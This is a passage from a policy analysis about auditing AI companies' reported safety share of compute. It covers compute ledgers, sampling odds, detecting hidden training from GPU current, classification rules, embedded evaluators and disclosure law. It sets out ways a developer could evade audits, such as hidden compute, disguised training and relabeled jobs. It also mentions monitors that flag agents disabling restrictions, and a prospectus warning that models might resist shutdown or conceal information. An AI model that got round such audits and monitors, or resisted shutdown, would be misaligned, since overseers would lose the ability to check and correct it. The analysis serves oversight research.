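| Detailed accounts | Not public | Funders hold budgets and reports |
| Project descriptions | Published papers, but no list of projects behind the safety figures | Public summaries of some funded projects |
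| An agreed definition | None across the industry | Each funder sets its own |

Detecting bunching requires many firms as well as a threshold. If ten AI companies had to report a safety share of at least 25% and four reported 26%, nobody could tell whether those four were bunching just above the threshold or had landed there by chance.

More fundamentally, the accounting test can't distinguish relabeling from a real increase in safety work at an AI company with a fixed amount of computing. A Chinese firm could do more research without spending less on travel, so a fall in other expenses was suspicious. The AI company has to take computing for extra safety work from something else. If it uses 20% for safety and 60% for capability, it will report 25% and 55% whether it moves five points from capability to real safety research or only relabels five points of capability work as safety. To tell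 the difference, an auditor would have to examine the computing jobs, or a random sample of them.

Research spending also has accounting standards, which safety research lacks. In China, tax invoices from suppliers made it hard for firms to invent research expenses, though firms could still misclassify real expenses as research. Invoices would be even less useful for checking the share of spending reported as safety research, because a relabeled training run uses real chips and electricity.

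Re-coding is more practical, at least for grants. Climate finance still had no universal definition in April 2026 (Climate Funds Update, 2026), but researchers could test each label against the OECD's written rule. They could likewise test NSF's grants against its rule excluding safety gains that come mainly from better standard performance. For a company, they could use any counting rule it had published, but they would need the list of projects it had counted.

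Aid officials often wrote too little in their project descriptions, which made some genuine climate projects look mislabeled. Descriptions of AI safety grants would probably cause the opposite error, because applicants write them to persuade safety reviewers. A re-coding study would probably miss relabeling unless it also used the resulting papers.

Dual-purpose work would still cause more disagreement than in either older field. Few people would call office furniture research, but RLHF has serious defenders as safety work. UNCTAD recommends dividing dual-purpose aid projects proportionally between their aims. That is possible when a donor pays for a road and a flood wall to protect it, because each has its own cost. But a single RLHF training run can make a model both safer and more useful, and there may be no separate safety part to price. Researchers re-coding AI projects should therefore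 publish their counts under several rules, so readers can see how much the result depends on the definition.

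## Proposals to log, classify and audit compute

An auditor needs records of individual jobs to tell whether a company has moved computing into safety research or only changed the labels. On November 17, 2026, Dean and Larsen described how a company could produce these records. Their main aim is to slow AI development, but the audited figures they want companies to publish would help detect relabeling even without a limit on capability work.

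### What the ledger records

Each company would log every job it runs, the number of chip-hours the job used, and enough detail to trace the job's purpose. The details would vary with the type of job.

| Type of job | What the log records, besides the chip type and time | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started | Whether a "safety" job used a capability project's code and data |
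| Serving customers | Customer account, model, amount of text, and whether the results feed into training | Whether the company trains on work it reports as customer service |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, amount of text, whether the results feed into training, and any research jobs launched | Whether a coding agent was helping to build the next model |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and the jobs it monitors | Whether the monitor was watching anything |

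For the last three types, the log would also keep transcripts, except where the company has agreed not to store the data.

The links between jobs would show, for example, that one team had trained the next coding agent on the best runs from another team's safety test. The auditor could then ask the company to reclassify the test.

The company then converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as the work an Nvidia H100 chip does in an hour. Suppose safety researchers use 30,000 hours on H100s and capability researchers use 70,000 hours on newer chips. Safety accounts for 30% of research computing by hours alone. If each newer chip does the work of three H100s, the 70,000 hours become 210,000 and safety's share falls to 12.5%. If each does the work of 2.5, the share is 14.6%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that readers can redo the calculation.

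Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, which counts any job that improves capability as capability work. Spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use go on a separate line, so readers can leave them out of the total.

The company publishes the resulting split and explains how it made and checked the estimate. It also lists likely mistakes and any discrepancies a third-party auditor could not resolve, estimates its error rate, and describes about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

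### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

The more computing a project uses, the more likely it is to appear in the sample, so a company can't hide one very large training run among hundreds of small safety studies. Splitting the run into 20 smaller projects wouldn't change their combined chance of selection, although each project might look less suspicious.

Suppose a share *m* of the computing under "non-capabilities" belongs somewhere else, and a reviewer who reads about a mislabeled project recognises it with probability *r*. If the draws are independent, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 30 is

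1 − (1 − *mr*)³⁰.

| Mislabeled share of the category | Reviewers recognise every case | They recognise one in five | They recognise one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 96% | 45% | 6% |
| 25% | Over 99% | 79% | 14% |

A sample of 30 is therefore good at catching obvious mislabeling. If reviewers can recognise every mislabeled case and find none in the sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 9.5% of the category is mislabeled. In Dean and Larsen's example, where non-capabilities research takes 4% of all computing, that is less than 0.4% of the total.

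Sampling is much less effective when someone can defend the work as safety research, as with RLHF. Sampling more projects helps, but better project descriptions may help more. A reviewer learns almost nothing from "improving model honesty", but can compare a description with the log if it includes which model the team trained, what it measured and who used the result.

### Misclassified work and computing outside the ledger

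Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry particularly about misclassified capability work and outside computing, and recommend that each disclosure explicitly deny both.

In their example of a slowdown, Dean and Larsen count customer service that feeds back into training as capability work, which would create pressure to relabel it.

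| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, without training on the results | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company that still wanted 25% for capability work could report the extra five points as non-capabilities research, raising that category from 11% to 16%. Almost a third of the category would be mislabeled. A sample of 30 would probably reveal this if the mislabeled projects were ordinary training runs, but might not if they were dual-purpose projects with a plausible safety rationale.

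A compute log can also understate capability work when every entry is correct, because the company may use computing that the log doesn't cover. Suppose the log covers 100 units of computing, 15 of them for capability work, and a partner runs another 20 units of capability research for the company. The company reports 15%, but the true share is 35 out of 120, or about 29%. Lifland divides the audit into two tasks: checking that the computing visible to auditors follows the claimed split, and checking that the company isn't using any other computing. He also points out that a company could do AI research through a model it sells to outsiders, or through a competitor's model. In either case, the work might look like ordinary customer use.

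Auditors can roughly check the total against financial accounts. Gan found that, in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that developer's ledger attributed half of its computing to customers, the auditor would have reason to ask why the two records differ.

### Measuring the electricity

Inspectors might also check some declarations from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire and detects changes in current.

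Kimpson then built a detector using only examples of permitted work, in this case idling and inference, and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When he hid training by alternating it with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

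One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if 100,000 chips in a large data centre each gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about three a second. They would have to monitor a sample of chips or wait for repeated alarms before investigating.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was easy to notice. But if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could learn to treat it as permitted and then miss hidden training.

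This could help show that a data centre declared as serving customers isn't training models, but it wouldn't show whether a training run is safety research. Safety researchers also train models, so the permitted recording would have to include training, and the detector would lose the contrast it relies on.

### Where the 6% error comes from

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade them. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the 6% is best read as a claim that the problem is manageable.

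The effect of a 6% error depends on whether it is 6% of all computing or 6% of the reported capability figure. Dean and Larsen estimate that the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI would begin about a year later if capability work were limited to 15% of computing from January 2027. If the error is 6% of all computing, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing, its research would be about 18% faster than the auditor thought. If the error is 6% of the capability figure, the company might be using 15.9%, and its research would be only 3% faster.

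An error small enough to tolerate when the goal is to slow AI development could make an estimate of safety's share of compute useless. In the example, an error of six percentage points would be larger than the whole non-capabilities category before the slowdown.

A trial could measure how often auditors miss mislabeled jobs. Staff who aren't involved in the audit could plant 50 of them in a copy of the ledger and see how many the auditors found. If the auditors found 40, they would be missing about one in five cases of that kind. They might miss more in practice, since a company that wanted to deceive them would spend longer disguising the jobs.

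### Defining "capabilities activities"

Even a perfect log of compute use needs a rule for classifying its entries. Westover and Sheffield propose three criteria for a definition of "capabilities activities". First, restricting the compute used for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still have that effect if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

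Reviewers need a high rate of agreement to show that a definition works, because most work at an AI company is clearly capability work and they will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each label 90% of projects "capability" and 10% "non-capability", but assign the labels at random. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Reviewers who agree on 90% of projects have therefore achieved only 44% of the possible improvement over chance, (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82). A test of any definition should report this measure, called Cohen's kappa, alongside simple agreement.

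Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting capability work can also be expressed as a threshold. If wrongly exempting a capability project does four times as much harm as wrongly restricting a harmless one, a reviewer should classify a project as capability work when there is more than a 20% chance that it is. At 20%, the two mistakes have equal expected harm. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Much of the disagreement about borderline projects may be about which mistake is worse.

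They also treat activities that use very little computing as negligible, which spares auditors many arguments. The exemption needs a limit on the total as well as on each activity, because 1,000 jobs that each use 0.01% of a company's computing add up to 10%. An exempt project may also matter a good deal to someone measuring a company's safety work. For example, a researcher who spends a year studying one small model uses almost no computing.

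If the exemptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both. That would make a limit on capability work easier to enforce. But without the safety exemption, safety research would be counted as capability work, and the ledger would no longer show what share of compute went to safety.

### Three hard cases

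Reducing hallucinations with better training data would usually count as capability work under these principles, because the data will probably improve a general model at other tasks too. If a company could exempt such training by calling it "factual accuracy", it could exempt much of its ordinary training. A tool that checks drug doses in one medical product is more plausibly narrow product development, since it does little to help build the next model, but that alone wouldn't make it safety research.

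Training a monitor is a stronger candidate for exemption. A team might train a small model to read an AI agent's actions and flag attempts to disable its restrictions. If the company uses the monitor only for that, the work fits the description of a narrow safety activity. But a monitor that recognises bad code can also score a coding agent's answers during training, and using it that way helps build a more capable agent.

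The company may not decide to reuse the monitor until months after it has published the original figure. A fair rule would let it report the monitor as safety work at first, then require a correction if another team reuses it. Otherwise the company would have to predict every later use, or classify all monitors as capability work in case one is reused. The ledger's links between jobs would make the correction possible.

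Automated safety research is the hardest of these cases because the same AI agent can often run both safety and capability experiments. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute to make an agent better at research and 40 to have it study deception in other models. The 60 units are capability work, whatever the company first uses the agent for. The 40 units could be narrow safety research if the results are useful mainly for detecting deception. If the experiments also produce a faster way to train models, Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting suggests classifying the 40 units as capability work.

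A company could reasonably object that this hides the purpose of the 40 units. The ledger could address this by recording purpose and effect separately, for example as "purpose: safety; capability effect: substantial". A regulator limiting AI progress could then count the units as capability work, while a reader interested in the company's safety effort could still see that they were used for safety purposes.

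### The same company under different rules

Anthropic's published rule classifies work that advances safety and capability equally as capability work. This rule is stricter than counting all work with a safety benefit as safety work, but much looser than Dean and Larsen's. A hypothetical company with 100 units of research compute illustrates the difference.

| Project | Units | Effect on capability |
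|---|---|---|
| Studying a model's inner workings | 4 | None |
| Training a monitor to flag sabotage | 3 | Minimal |
| Reducing factual errors | 8 | Equal to its effect on safety |
| Automated safety research | 10 | Substantial, but smaller than its effect on safety |
| Everything else | 75 | Main purpose |

| What the company counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Only work with no positive capability effect | 4% |
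| Work with minimal capability effects as well | 7% |
| Work that does more for safety than for capability, with ties counted as capability | 17% |
| All work with a safety benefit | 25% |

Anthropic's rule gives 17%, assuming it counts a project in full once staff judge that it benefits safety more than capabilities. Dean and Larsen's proposal could give either 4% or 7%, because they define capability computing as anything with a positive effect on capabilities but also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects. An auditor would need to know which standard to apply, since almost any successful experiment might teach a company something about building models.

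The stricter rule should be easier to audit because a reviewer only has to find one meaningful capability benefit. In close cases, Anthropic's staff must weigh the capability benefit against the benefit to safety.

However, Anthropic's rule better reflects what the company is trying to do. The automated safety research in the example might be its most valuable safety project, and the company would report none of it under Dean and Larsen's rule.

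### Embedded outside evaluators

Someone outside the company has to examine the records, whatever rule the company uses. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies have since made agreements with outside groups, on different terms.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given employee-level access to six people from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk,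 except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

METR is the only group at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without asking first.

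Talking to staff could help METR learn why a team did a piece of work, which is hard to tell from logs. A log might show that a team trained a model on 100,000 examples of honest answers. The engineer who ran the job could say whether the team was studying deception or trying to please a large customer. Engineers may not always be candid with an outsider, but an evaluator who works in the same office for months has more chances to notice an explanation that doesn't fit the facts.

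The exceptions could still hinder an audit. Job records can reveal how a company builds its models, so Anthropic could withhold some of those an auditor most needs. Without customer data, METR might also struggle to check whether computing listed as customer service actually supported AI research.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed the evidence for a safety share without good reason, readers would know to distrust the share, even though they couldn't calculate a better one.

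METR's agreed access to Anthropic covers risks, incidents and safety practices. It isn't an audit of Anthropic's computing, and nothing announced in October committed METR to checking how individual jobs are classified. A ledger would give evaluators a defined set of records to test, and they could then ask staff about the doubtful ones.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, for what it called a first phase. They include METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, welcomed the choice of groups in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found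 plausible. He noted that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise and hoped the pilot would lead to that level of access.

### Confidentiality and cost

Companies have real reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic regards information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae. A rival that learned how much computing went into a new training method could guess that the method was promising. Writing about both companies in December, thezvi thought they had not given evaluators full employee-like access because protecting their intellectual property made it expensive and annoying.

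With a ledger, an auditor could examine a company's code and datasets while the public sees only totals and brief project descriptions. Publishing totals every three months instead of every two weeks would reveal less about the timing of individual training runs. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, since a regulator could enforce a limit using private, verified figures. The public total matters more for relabeling, because the people a company may want to impress include job applicants, investors and journalists.

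The objection that there are too few auditors is harder to answer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and compared the team unfavourably with the large groups of examiners inside big banks. Krell still thought the arrangement was better than having no evaluators, and wanted their number to grow as models become more capable.

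With random sampling, auditors can estimate how many records are wrong without reading them all. If checking one project properly takes one person a day, including conversations with its staff, then checking thirty projects every two weeks would take 30 of the 60 working days available to a team of six. That would leave the team only half its time for hidden computing, dangerous behaviour and everything else. A separate audit team would make more sense, and a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing could afford one.

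The company's own costs may be larger. It would need to label jobs across different types of chip, preserve the links between those jobs, and stop teams from running work outside the system. Smaller developers would find this harder, so a rule could exempt companies that use less than a set amount of compute. The rule would need to count compute they rent or use through partners, or a large developer could move research to a small, exempt one.

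### Disputed judgments and useful dual-purpose work

Some classifications will remain in dispute even after the auditor has seen everything. Suppose a company and its auditor agree that 4% of research computing is safety work and disagree about another 3%. The audit should then report a range of 4% to 7% and describe the disputed projects, because a single figure would hide the disagreement. Dean and Larsen's requirement to report unresolved discrepancies would allow this.

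A limit on capability work could also discourage projects that help safety. Suppose a dual-purpose project needs 2% of a company's compute and the strict rule counts it as capability work. When capability work takes 66% of compute, the project uses about 3% of that allocation. If capability work were limited to 15% of compute, the project would use more than 13% of the allocation. It would also compete with projects that promise much larger commercial gains. The company might cancel it even if it were the best way to make the next model safer.

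Narrow safety research would get more compute. In the slowdown example, non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, so a team studying deception could do almost three times as much work. Whether that outweighs the lost dual-purpose work depends on whether the most useful safety methods also make models more capable, as Anthropic argues they often do.

A small separate allowance could protect some dual-purpose projects. If a company could use up to 3% of its computing for such work outside the main limit, it wouldn't have to choose between those projects and ordinary capability research. But teams would have an incentive to label capability projects as dual-purpose until the allowance was full. Auditors could examine every project in the category, not just a sample, because it would be small and would contain most of the disputes over classification.

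Other proposals avoid the classification problem by restricting research more broadly. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing for inference. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard limit on all the computing a company uses for internal research and development, as part of a layered set of restrictions.

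If a limit on computing covered all research, a company would gain nothing by calling a capability project "safety", because both would use the same allowance. Auditors would still have to look for hidden computing and for research disguised as serving customers, but they would not have to decide whether RLHF counts as safety research. Safety research would have to compete with capability work for the same computing. A government could prevent this by reserving part of the allowance for safety, but auditors would then have to go back to deciding what counts as safety.

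## Disclosure laws and liability for false safety claims

Several laws already penalise false statements about AI safety. Whether they would apply to relabeling depends on what a company claims and where it publishes the claim.

Suppose a developer announces that 25% of its research computing goes to "safety", but 10 of those 25 percentage points went to reducing factual errors that customers had complained about. The developer's legal risk would differ depending on whether it published the figure in a blog post, in a document that state law requires, or in a prospectus for investors.

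### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company can meet these requirements without revealing how much it spends on safety.

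SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, to cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model, for example, helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

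The developer in the example claimed only that the computing went to "safety", which could mean many things besides preventing such incidents. This vagueness makes the claim safer for the company under SB 53, because California's attorney general would struggle to show that it was about catastrophic risk at all. The claim would be much easier to challenge if the company had written that 25% went to "preventing catastrophic risk", since ten of those percentage points went to work on factual errors.

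The law also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably cover an honest misjudgment about a dual-purpose project, but probably not moving a project under a safety heading after managers had approved it as product work.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If real safety work costs $40 million a point, as in the earlier incentive example, that fine wouldn't deter relabeling even if the state caught every case.

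Dean and Larsen would put compute disclosures in SB 53 frameworks first and in financial filings later. The first step could matter more than the small penalty suggests, because a large developer is legally required to follow its own framework, so a company that wrote a counting rule into its framework would have to apply it. But the company could choose a generous rule, or change the rule later and publish its reasons.

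New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't require developers to report a safety share either, so a developer would run the greatest risk by including a false one in a document the Act does require.

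Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which should make false statements easier to catch. But an auditor checking whether a company followed its framework has little reason to verify its count of safety projects unless the framework includes that count. California's AB 1405, a 2026 measure, sets up a registry of AI auditors. The registry is useful for identifying auditors, but it doesn't give them a company's job records or a definition of safety research.

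### The EU and the White House accord

European rules come closest to requiring companies to disclose their resources. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the computing used to train each one, but only as a total. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control or help with biological weapons.

The EU's code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories promise that their management will check whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money and computing power. The code doesn't set a percentage or make companies publish the amounts.

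The European Commission can ask a provider for information it needs to check compliance, and it can fine a provider that gives a misleading answer. If the Commission asked how much computing the developer gave to work on systemic risk, the developer would risk a fine by including its ten points of customer work. Publishing the same figure in a blog post would be much less risky, because the Commission had not asked for it.

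The fine can reach 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its maximum fine would be about $138 million in 2026 and at least $489 million in 2027, counting only revenue from the first half of 2026. Fines of that size could deter relabeling that California's penalty would not.

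The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no comparable penalty because it is voluntary. As Gan describes it, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams make sure the controls work, independent auditors assess them, and a committee of the board oversees the results. An auditor could approve all of this without learning which projects a company calls safety research. (A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't might still face a consumer-protection case, if the claim was likely to influence customers.)

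The table compares the rules that set out what companies must disclose or have promised to do.

| Rule | What companies disclose or promise | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Risk framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework and reports of serious incidents | State oversight office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not required |
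| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documents, including training compute, and risk reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not required, but signatories promise appropriate resources |
| White House accord | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee | None | Not required |

Anthropic (2026) has proposed stricter rules for itself and its competitors. Its June *Advanced AI Framework* recommends that large developers certify each year that they have followed their safety frameworks, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Independent evaluators would read the unredacted risk reports and publish their views, including on whether the redactions were justified. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate the evaluators and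 assign the best ones at random.

The proposal would ban "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about following the framework, required evaluations and required disclosures. A safety share isn't among those disclosures, so the developer in the example would again escape liability unless it had put the figure in its framework. A law like this wouldn't cover most relabeling, because the proposal concentrates on four catastrophic risks and how well companies control them. It is reasonable to care more about that than about spending.

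### When a claim misleads investors

Securities law covers more kinds of statement because it protects investors from being misled about anything material. American courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given the other information available.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought several cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2024. In March it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

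In June the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a startup that claimed to use AI to help companies hire. The SEC alleged that she raised at least $21 million, partly by lying about how many customers the company had and who they were. Joonko was private, so a developer doesn't have to be publicly traded to be liable for what it tells investors.

In each case the SEC could compare a specific claim with the facts. It could do much the same with a developer that reported 20% when its own records showed 8%. The developer whose figure includes ten percentage points of work on factual errors is harder to pursue, because it could reply that fewer errors make people safer and that this is what it means by safety.

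The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, about opinions in registration statements, suggests how a court might treat that reply. A sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If the developer wrote "we believe 25% of our research computing supports safety", investors would probably assume that somebody had looked at the projects. The company would risk liability if nobody had, or if its planning records listed the work under customer complaints.

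Even a false figure might not be material. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Gan calculates that at least 73% of its compute spending, which would be about $6.5 billion, was not used to serve paying customers. If all of that was research, relabeling 10% of it would move about $650 million between headings. Revenue, total costs and profit would stay the same, so an auditor of the financial accounts would have no reason to notice.

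Under SEC guidance, companies can't treat a misstatement as immaterial just because it has little effect on the accounts. The guidance lists effects on regulatory compliance among the factors to consider. If the law set a minimum share for safety research, a false report of that share would therefore be easier to treat as material, since a company below the minimum could face fines or restrictions that its investors would want to know about.

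Investment advisers also may not advertise a material fact unless they have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate it if the SEC asks. AI developers have no equivalent duty when they publish a safety share, though the standard could suit these figures well. Under it, a company would need to record its classifications and the reasons for them before announcing a number, and a regulator could ask for those records without first suspecting fraud.

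Employees who report securities violations can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. The settlements with the two advisers were too small to qualify, but a case against a large developer might qualify. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but it would be less help to an engineer who knew only that the company had labeled a customer project "safety".

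### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold 956 million of them at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). People who bought those shares can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that Anthropic knew it was false. For a misstatement in a blog post or interview, they would generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless.

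The possible damages are far larger than any penalty under state AI law, but they cover only losses below the offering price. If a false statement in the registration documents came to light and the price fell to $80, buyers could claim up to $3 a share, or about $2.9 billion in total. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, so they would have to fall about 15% from there before anyone had such a claim. Anthropic could also reduce the damages by showing that something else had caused the fall.

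That gives a company good reason to be careful about which numbers it puts in a prospectus. Gan takes Anthropic's 6% safety share from the company's September post, where the company said the figure rested on best-effort labels for one week. Anyone who called the figure misleading would have to address those caveats.

In the registration statement, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Gan's figure of at least 73% is everything else, including free users, internal use and some safety work, so it doesn't measure the share that goes to capability research.

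The accounts help convert the 6% into a share of all computing. If all computing not used for paying customers (73% of the total) went to research, safety's share would be about 4.4%. If free users and non-research internal use took up 18 of those 73 points, it would be 3.3%, the same as the earlier estimate. Both calculations depend on the July week being typical and on dollars being a fair guide to computing. The prospectus narrows down the denominator but not the numerator, which is the computing used for safety.

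Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace. Such delays may cost a lot in lost sales without using any computing for safety work. A safety share would not count them, so a company that relied more on caution than on research would look worse than it was.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If so, companies may be tempted to understate their safety work in a prospectus, rather than overstate it as they do when relabeling, because some investors will think the computing used for safety could have earned money. A company that gave regulators a high figure for safety computing and investors a low one would be taking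 a serious risk, since anyone could compare the two.

Anthropic said more about risk in general. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported that about 80 of the 261 main pages in an earlier version of the prospectus covered risk factors, while 48 described the business. Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down or conceal information. But companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the number of pages doesn't show how much they spend on reducing the risks.

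A formal filing can make a missing number obvious. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first confidential draft included a table for its contractual obligations, but the company left it blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of October 26. A week later it filled the table in, with obligations totalling $895.4 billion. Readers had noticed the blank because the table had a place for the number. A prospectus has no usual place for a safety share, so few people will notice when a company leaves it out. SEC staff reviewing a filing can ask a company to substantiate its business claims, but they can't ask it to substantiate a safety share it never claimed.

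### Should companies have to publish a safety share?

The strongest reason to require companies to report the share of compute they spend on safety is to make them comparable, since each now chooses its own denominator. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. If each company had devoted 6% of its research compute to safety, safety's share of total compute spending would have been about 4.5% at OpenAI in 2024 and 3% in 2025, and about 3.6% at Anthropic in 2025.

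| Company and year | Research as a share of compute spending | Safety as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 75% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 3.6% |

Safety would have stayed at 6% of OpenAI's research while its share of the total fell by a third. A rule requiring companies to report both figures would reveal this and stop them from switching to whichever looked better that year.

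If companies had to report a figure, an auditor or a court could also test a claim that companies can now leave vague. Dean and Larsen expect liability to make executives check the figure, but warn that executives might still lie, staff might hide the truth from them, and the figure could become a target.

A disclosure rule can turn a company's safety share into a target, and the risk depends on the reward attached to it. China's research tax break gave firms a large reward for reaching a threshold, and many relabeled expenses to reach it. A rule that only required publication would offer a smaller reward, mainly a better reputation. Companies would still have some reason to relabel, especially if journalists ranked them by safety share every year, but there would be no threshold at which one doubtful percentage point was worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

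The other worry is that companies would disclose less. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie*, that silence alone can't support a claim under the SEC's main rule against misleading statements to investors, although a half-truth can. A developer that volunteers a safety share therefore takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. Raising the penalties for false figures without requiring everyone to publish one would increase that risk, and the companies most likely to stop publishing might be the ones that had tried to be open.

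Under a mandate, companies can't stay silent, but they could respond in other ways. In the earlier example, where 4% of research computing was clearly safety work and another 3% was in dispute, lawyers would probably advise the company to publish 4%. That would understate its effort if the disputed work was useful, though a cautious 4% helps readers more than an unreliable 7%. Lawyers might also tell staff to stop recording doubts about how to classify projects, because those notes could later show that the company knew its figure was wrong. Auditors would then lose some of the best evidence of relabeling.

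There is little direct evidence on how AI companies would react to a requirement to publish a safety share, since nobody has imposed one. On balance, a mandatory breakdown looks better than a mandatory minimum, because it allows comparison without giving companies a target to meet. Each company would publish its counting rule, show dual-purpose work separately, and restate earlier figures when it changed the rule. The law could protect good-faith decisions made under the published rule and punish companies that knowingly departed from it.

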